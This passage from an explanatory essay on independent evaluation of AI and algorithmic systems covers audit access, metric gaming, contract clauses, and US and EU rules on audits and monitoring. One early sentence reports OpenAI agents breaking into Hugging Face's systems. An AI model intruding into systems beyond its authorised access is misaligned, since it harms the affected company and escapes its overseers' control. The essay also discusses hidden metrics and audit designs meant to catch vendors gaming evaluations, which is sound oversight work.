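That arrangement limited what the academics could study. Meta wouldn't let them invent and test new features for Facebook, and it refused one team's request for data on who follows whom. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other, and neither could anyone else without seeing what data Meta had.

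OpenAI had even more control over the investigation of how its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and couldn't query the main model involved.

A team that designs its own test is still not fully independent if it relies on someone else to run it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that controlled the design but not the computing power, data, funding or access to models were at most partly independent. In a 2025 international exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and translated test data, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing.

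Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, whether an AI auditor shares components with the system it checks, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The lowest grade becomes the grade for the whole audit. Averaging grades of 3, 3 and 0 would give a 2, but good grades on the first two criteria do little to make up for a lack of reliable evidence.

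Unaltered evidence can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a register of web pages in which 74 records were exactly 8,388,608 bytes long because the software stopped reading at that limit. They want each important record to show whether the observation finished, which population it came from and what it left out.

### What access costs

The operator usually has the best data, so an evaluator may have to depend on the operator's goodwill to learn enough. Lin and colleagues don't recommend excluding operators, because many evaluations would be impossible without them. They want the evaluator to disclose where the data, definitions and comparators came from, and to let others replicate the work where possible.

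Evaluators don't always need to see inside a system. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied their access to the target model, number of queries and computing power. When the auditors estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups, more queries and computing power helped more than greater access. When they tried to detect whether a developer had swapped the model's real response for its response to a different input, access was decisive. Both results come from simulations with small classifiers, so the amounts may not carry over to large systems. The chain in the alarm example can measure losses without reading the system's code, but it needs to know when each alarm was on.

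Developers can also give evaluators less access than they promised. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and in November the company signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations but concluded that the agreements fell short of the pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Apollo Research, one of the four, complained that OpenAI had limited its assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

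Terms agreed at the start can protect an evaluator who needs the operator's data. Under Social Science One's *Facebook Project FAQ*, Facebook could block a publication only if the publication broke the law or endangered users' privacy. If Facebook withheld relevant data, the academics in charge had to say so publicly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors choose their own metrics, disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. The audited company would still get a chance to correct factual errors, which is fair and improves the audit.

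### Slow, rare, disputed and private outcomes

When an outcome takes years to observe, an early indicator can guide decisions in the meantime if earlier trials showed that changes in the indicator accompanied changes in the outcome. A school might use first-term attendance while it waits to see who graduates. It should still follow the same pupils to graduation, in case attendance and graduation are no longer related.

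Several buyers may need to pool their data to measure rare outcomes. A chain with 100 burglaries a year can't detect a 10% fall, because chance alone moves the count by about 20 either way. With 1,000 burglaries across ten chains, chance moves the total by about 62, or 6%. The chains must define a burglary the same way. They must also publish their separate results, since an alarm that helps nine chains could harm the tenth. For very rare events, such as deaths in automated vehicles, collecting enough data may take years even with pooling.

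If people disagree about the outcome, several judges can label each case and the evaluator can show how much the result depends on the disagreement. A platform and its critics can then use the same figures even if they never agree on one standard. Suppose three judges had checked the 5,000 unflagged posts, and all three saw a violation in 15 posts, at least two in 25 and at least one in 35. If the number of correct flags stays at 9,500, recall is 76% when all three judges must see a violation for it to count, 66% when at least two must and 58% when one is enough.

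Adding more AI judges helps less than it seems. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges. The formula for shops in a patrol area also gives the equivalent of two independent judges when the correlation between the nine is about 0.44.

Evaluators can analyse private data in a *secure processing environment*, a controlled system for records too sensitive to hand over. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) proposes two checks on platforms' figures. One compares a platform's published reports with its entries in the EU's public database. This can expose contradictions, but both sources come from the platform, so they could agree and both be wrong. The other compares the database entries with the original posts. Evaluators should choose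 the sample of posts themselves, because a platform that chooses it strongly influences the result.

### When people start to game the new measure

Once a bonus or a contract depends on stocktakes, people will aim at stocktakes. Several patterns should make an evaluator suspicious:

- Stocktake losses fall, but insurance claims for the same shops don't.
- The figure jumps in the week that someone changes a definition or a form.
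- Many losses fall just under the amount at which the measure starts to count them.
- More shops postpone their stocktake or report the cause of a loss as unknown.
- Shops that expect an inspection improve and the others don't.

Each of these gives the evaluator particular records to look at, but none proves gaming. A new form, for example, may be better than the old one.

Rotating the sample makes preparation harder. If outside stocktakers visit 20 of the 200 shops each quarter, with a new random selection each time, every shop has a 34% chance of at least one visit in a year, and no manager knows when it will come. Changing the measure itself is more disruptive because it breaks the comparison with earlier years. The evaluator can run the old and new measures together for a year, or keep a fixed set of questions and rotate the rest.

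A hidden measure is one that the operator can't see while adjusting the system, like the blind metric in He and colleagues' experiments with coding agents. The definition of success should stay public, since it's unfair to judge a vendor on an outcome that nobody mentioned. The evaluator needs to hide only the particular shops, posts or test questions. These samples become less reliable with repeated use, as a held-out test set does when developers keep checking it, so the evaluator should retire each one after a set number of uses.

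Vendors may also treat an auditor's cases differently from everyone else's. To check for this, the evaluator can randomly assign each case to be submitted either openly or through an ordinary customer account. If the error rate is 2% on the open cases and 6% on the others, and the samples are large enough to rule out chance, 6% is the better estimate of the error rate customers get.

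## Requiring independent measurement by contract and law

Most of these checks need the vendor's cooperation, which a vendor is most willing to promise before the buyer signs. A contract binds one vendor, while a law can bind a whole industry. Either can require someone to measure an outcome, such as the value of goods lost to burglars. But it might require only an internal score, such as the share of alerts without a complaint, or a process, such as writing a risk plan. A company can follow a required process perfectly without anyone learning whether its product works.

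### Rewriting a performance clause

Suppose the burglar alarm company offers the chain this clause:

> The Vendor guarantees that 95% of alerts will be accurate. An alert is accurate unless the Customer disputes it within 14 days.

The alarm met that standard in its first year, when its precision was 15%. The clause also ignores missed burglaries. (New York's gunshot contract did count missed shootings, but extra false alerts raised the score.) The chain could propose these terms instead:

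> 1. The alarm's purpose is to reduce the value of goods lost to burglary, as measured by stocktakes.
> 2. Every quarter, an evaluator chosen by the Customer checks a random sample of alerts and a random sample of nights without an alert. The evaluator reports false alerts, missed burglaries and cases that nobody could resolve.
> 3. The Vendor gives the Customer the full log of every alarm, including the hours it was on. The Customer may share the log with the evaluator and publish the results.
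> 4. For the first year, the Vendor installs the alarm in only 100 of the 200 shops, which the evaluator picks at random. The contract ends after that year unless losses in those shops are at least 10% lower than in the other 100.

The renewal target in the last term has to allow for chance. Suppose the estimated reduction in losses has a standard error of 5 percentage points. An alarm that truly cuts losses by 10%, which is exactly the target, would miss it half the time. One that cuts them by 15% would meet it 84% of the time, and a useless one would meet it 2% of the time. If the vendor thinks those odds are too harsh, the two sides can agree on a larger trial. With four times as many independent shops, the standard error would halve, and the alarm that cuts losses by 15% would meet the target 98% of the time.

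### What US federal agencies must ask for

American federal agencies already have to include some of these terms. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, applies to contracts from solicitations issued since about the end of September 2025 and to contracts renewed since then. Vendors must give agencies the access and time to evaluate a system independently. Any such evaluation must use test data that the agency has defined. The memo also recommends that agencies hide the data from the vendor and make them as similar as possible to what the system will process in use.

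Hidden test data prevent a vendor from training on the answers, but they still measure the system's output, not what happens to people. The memo comes closer to measuring outcomes when it advises agencies on bonuses to consider whether the metrics are tied to "desired business and mission outcomes" and can measure performance at the start. Agencies should also evaluate a system's value periodically and set criteria for retiring it, but only where practicable. They may let vendors run the tests under close monitoring. A contract can't stop an agency from sharing test results internally, but the memo doesn't guarantee a right to publish them, so an agency that wants that right has to negotiate it.

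A companion memo from OMB, M-25-21, sets stricter rules for *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Its list of presumed high-impact uses includes predicting recidivism and detecting benefit fraud. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes" and assess its expected benefit compared with the existing procedure. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review that assessment. After deployment, the agency must monitor for harm and stop using a system that doesn't comply.

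These rules require a comparison, which many vendors' figures lack, but that comparison is a forecast. Agencies must have processes for evaluating effectiveness, although the minimum practices don't require them to compare the outcome later with that of a group without the system.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 of them had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact systems and retired four others or moved them back to development. NASA said its only high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed the independent review was unfinished. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security had not published updated inventories.

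The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy reclassified some systems as not high-impact, which exempted those systems. Some of those decisions may have been right, since one concerned a system for managing records. But reclassification makes the compliance rate a poor guide to how much testing agencies do. If six of an agency's ten high-impact systems comply, reclassifying the other four raises its compliance rate from 60% to 100% without any new testing.

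In August 2026 the US Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants usually isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The office reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a tool can strongly influence a decision without making it. In the experiment on labelling quotations, people who saw a model's suggestions tended to go along with them, which supports this objection. An agency could test how independent its reviewers are by hiding the AI's assessment from some of them at random.

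The minimum practices have outlasted a change of president. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the Biden and Trump versions to the same decade of advocacy. Contract language is still changing. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, issued AI-specific terms effective October 19, 2026, including changes that industry groups had requested.

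### Audits and data access under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission an independent audit every year. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examines the first 19 audit reports, published in late 2024.

The auditors tested whether each company had met its duties under the Act, such as publishing transparency reports and sending its moderation decisions to the EU database, and they found errors. When they applied the retailer Zalando's own method to its data, their numbers differed from the ones it had published. LinkedIn had no written list of the steps that produced its figures, so its auditor could not reach a conclusion about them.

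This is mostly an audit of processes and internal scores. A platform can pass by counting its removals correctly, even if many of them were mistakes, because the Act sets no target for accuracy or for users' exposure to abuse. The audit rules don't define a material error, and they let companies set many of their own benchmarks. YouTube, for instance, set itself a four-day deadline for sending each decision to the database and missed it for 14% of them. A platform that gave itself a month would probably have looked better with the same delays.

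Auditors can also miss contradictions between a company's records. FTI Consulting found that X had met its duty to submit decisions to the database. Yet X's transparency report listed 19,828 automated actions under its terms of service, while the database had no decisions from X marked as automated. FTI also concluded that X gave researchers the required access to public data, although the European Commission had preliminarily found that it did not. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to provide that access.

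Article 40 is a more promising route to independent measurement. It lets researchers approved by a national regulator request unpublished platform data to study systemic risks and the measures against them. Since the researcher defines the question, a study could relabel a random sample of posts that a platform left up. The procedure for approved researchers started in October 2025, and Davy thinks it will take time to learn what such requests can reveal. This route also depends on researchers volunteering, because the Act doesn't require anyone to carry out a particular study.

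### Monitoring by the provider under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, including deaths and breaches of fundamental rights law, generally within 15 days of learning about them.

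These duties concern real harm but depend largely on the provider's own data. The provider writes the monitoring plan and has to report an incident only after finding a link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one. Organisations that use the system must also report serious incidents they identify. But an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects will seldom know why, so the provider and the employer might not hear about the error.

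The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and no later than August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. Anyone relying on the rules will need to check which date applies to the system.

### State laws for frontier developers

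California, New York and Illinois regulate companies that develop the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

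A safety framework is a process requirement. Incident reports come closer to measuring outcomes, but they cover only errors that developers identify themselves. New York's shorter deadline will speed up reports of incidents a developer has recognised, but it won't reveal those the developer has missed. As with the federal crash reports for automated vehicles, a count of incidents means little without a measure of exposure.

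Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the auditors check only whether a developer followed its published framework, a developer that promised little could pass easily. Auditors would learn much more by drawing a random sample of agent runs and looking for unreported incidents.

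### The example of drugs and medical devices

American drug law has required evidence of outcomes for much longer. Since 1962 a manufacturer has had to show through adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug works before selling it. The manufacturer usually designs, runs and pays for the trials, much as an AI vendor scores its own product. However, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can object to the choice of outcome in advance, the trial has a comparator, and the agency's statisticians can reanalyse the data on individual patients. Most AI buyers have none of these safeguards. The example suggests that who pays for an evaluation matters less when someone else controls the definition of success and can recalculate the result.

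The FDA also grants *accelerated approval* based on a surrogate endpoint, provided that the company later confirms the benefit. In 2011 it approved Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, because a trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks. A second trial, published in 2019, found neither fewer early births nor healthier babies, and the FDA withdrew its approval in 2023. Since 2022 the agency has been able to require that the confirming trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

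Medical devices often face a lower standard. The FDA clears most of the devices it reviews because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a new clinical trial. Manufacturers must then report deaths and serious injuries, and hospitals must also report deaths, so the regulator doesn't depend entirely on the seller. A hospital told that AI software is "FDA-cleared" should still ask whether anyone has tested its effect on patients.

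### Who appoints and pays the auditor

The best evidence on this question comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

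Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when in fact 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Because the experiment introduced these changes together, it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. A chimney reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about a platform's moderation.

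Under the DSA, the platform chooses and pays its auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, the auditor can't have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, and the same firm can't audit a platform for more than ten years in a row. During those ten years, the auditor still has a reason to keep its client happy.

Zornetta's figures suggest that an audit's outcome may depend on which firm conducts it. In the first 19 audits, auditors reached no conclusion on 57 duties for lack of evidence, and 55 of those were in the four audits by Deloitte. EY carried out about half of the audits and had none. Deloitte's clients may have kept worse records, or Deloitte may have demanded stronger evidence. To find out, a regulator could send a second firm to recheck a random tenth of the duties at each platform.

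Letting the other side choose would replace one incentive with another. In the DSA's out-of-court disputes, the user picks the body that decides and the platform generally pays for it, so a body that often rules for users may attract more cases. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that one such body, User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases and in 72.1% of cases with a full legal review. Two of the article's authors work at User Rights. Procedure explains part of the difference between the two figures. When User Rights needed a platform to supply restricted content, it had to decide 66% of those cases with information missing, and it nearly always ruled for the user. Users also choose which decisions to dispute, so neither figure proves bias.

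Reformers therefore propose taking the choice away from both sides. A regulator could charge each company a levy based on its size, put the money in a common fund and assign auditors at random from an approved list. The list would have to be long enough for random assignment to work, and few firms now have the required expertise. Alternatively, a public body could do the measuring. NHTSA buys the cars for its crash-test ratings from ordinary dealers, so manufacturers can't supply specially prepared ones. A public body is less independent when it measures the government's own systems, as when the Justice Department pays for the yearly checks of PATTERN.

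### Objections to mandatory measurement

Small firms have reason to worry about cost. The audit of a million posts in the previous section required 6,000 checks. If two people judge each post and take three minutes each, that comes to 600 hours, or $24,000 at $40 an hour. A platform with a tenth as many posts would need nearly as many checks for the same precision, so the cost per post would be almost ten times as high.

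Size thresholds, such as the DSA's 45 million users, spare small firms this expense but leave a platform with 44 million users unaudited. Zornetta suggests checking smaller platforms' reports against the EU database, which would be cheap, but the platform supplies both records. A common fund could pay for independent checks on a small sample of posts from a few randomly chosen small platforms each year.

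Measurement can also delay the use of a helpful system. If an alarm prevents burglaries, every month of waiting costs the chain money. A staggered rollout reduces this cost because the first shops benefit while the evaluator collects data. OMB exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from its minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer approves and tracks them. Such an exemption needs an end date, or a vendor could keep a profitable pilot running for years without the required evidence, much as Makena stayed on sale.

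Companies often object to independent measurement by citing trade secrets and privacy. An evaluator can often measure an outcome without seeing a system's code. For the data that evaluators need, the DSA offers a reasonable compromise. If a researcher's request would expose trade secrets, a platform may ask the regulator to amend it, but the platform must suggest another way to provide suitable data. Privacy is a stronger objection when the records concern health or private messages. Evaluators can sample records to reduce the number of people affected, work in a secure processing environment, and publish only totals.

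Vendors object that they can't control the outcome. The alarm company doesn't hire the guards, and it can't stop a recession from increasing burglary. Measuring the chain's losses against those at comparison shops can account for the recession. To account for the guards, the contract could tie the monthly fee to audited precision and recall, which the vendor can improve, and base renewal on the change in losses. A vendor with a good detector would then get its full fee even if slow guards wasted the alerts, but the chain would have no duty to keep buying alerts that didn't reduce its losses.

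The hardest objection is that companies will aim at whatever metric a law names. Davy criticises the DSA for fixing its transparency metrics in the Act itself. The EU can't easily change them there, whereas companies quickly revise their own metrics when they find unexpected cases. But the Act's audit rules leave too much open, so companies partly set the standard for judging themselves.

A law can avoid both problems by specifying what must be measured and letting a regulator adjust how. For example, it could require platforms to measure how much abuse users receive, and require the regulator to publish the definition, the sampling method and any changes to either. Companies would lobby the regulator over the details, as they do now, but they couldn't quietly choose the definition that suits them.

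### A model requirement

A legislature or a large public buyer could adapt this text:

A supplier who claims that a system reduces a harm or improves a service must state the outcome, the people affected and the alternative used for comparison. The regulator assigns an evaluator, who is paid from a common fund. The evaluator measures the outcome from records that the supplier does not control, and includes cases that the system did not flag. The supplier must provide the data needed for this. The evaluator publishes the result and its uncertainty beside the supplier's own score within 18 months of launch. Permission to use the system then ends unless the buyer publicly explains why, given the result, it should continue.

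The last sentence doesn't tie renewal to a particular number. A court might keep a risk tool that leaves crime unchanged but leads to fewer people being jailed, and it should be free to do so if it explains why.

Requiring independent measurement would be excessive for many systems. A person who uses a spelling corrector sees its mistakes and can undo them at once. OMB's procurement memo already exempts common products such as word processors with minor AI features. An insurer that buys a forecast of its own costs can compare the forecast with the bills. If an outcome is so rare that one buyer would see a case every ten years, a yearly evaluation would reveal almost nothing, and reporting each incident to a shared register would be more useful.

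For a system that affects only its buyer, a rough calculation can settle the matter. Suppose the system costs $50,000 a year and there is a 20% chance that an evaluation would show it to be useless. Cancelling it would then save an expected

0.2 × $50,000 = $10,000 a year

A $24,000 evaluation is worth paying for when a contract has three years left, but not in its last year. When a system affects other people, as Robodebt did, the calculation should include their losses too.
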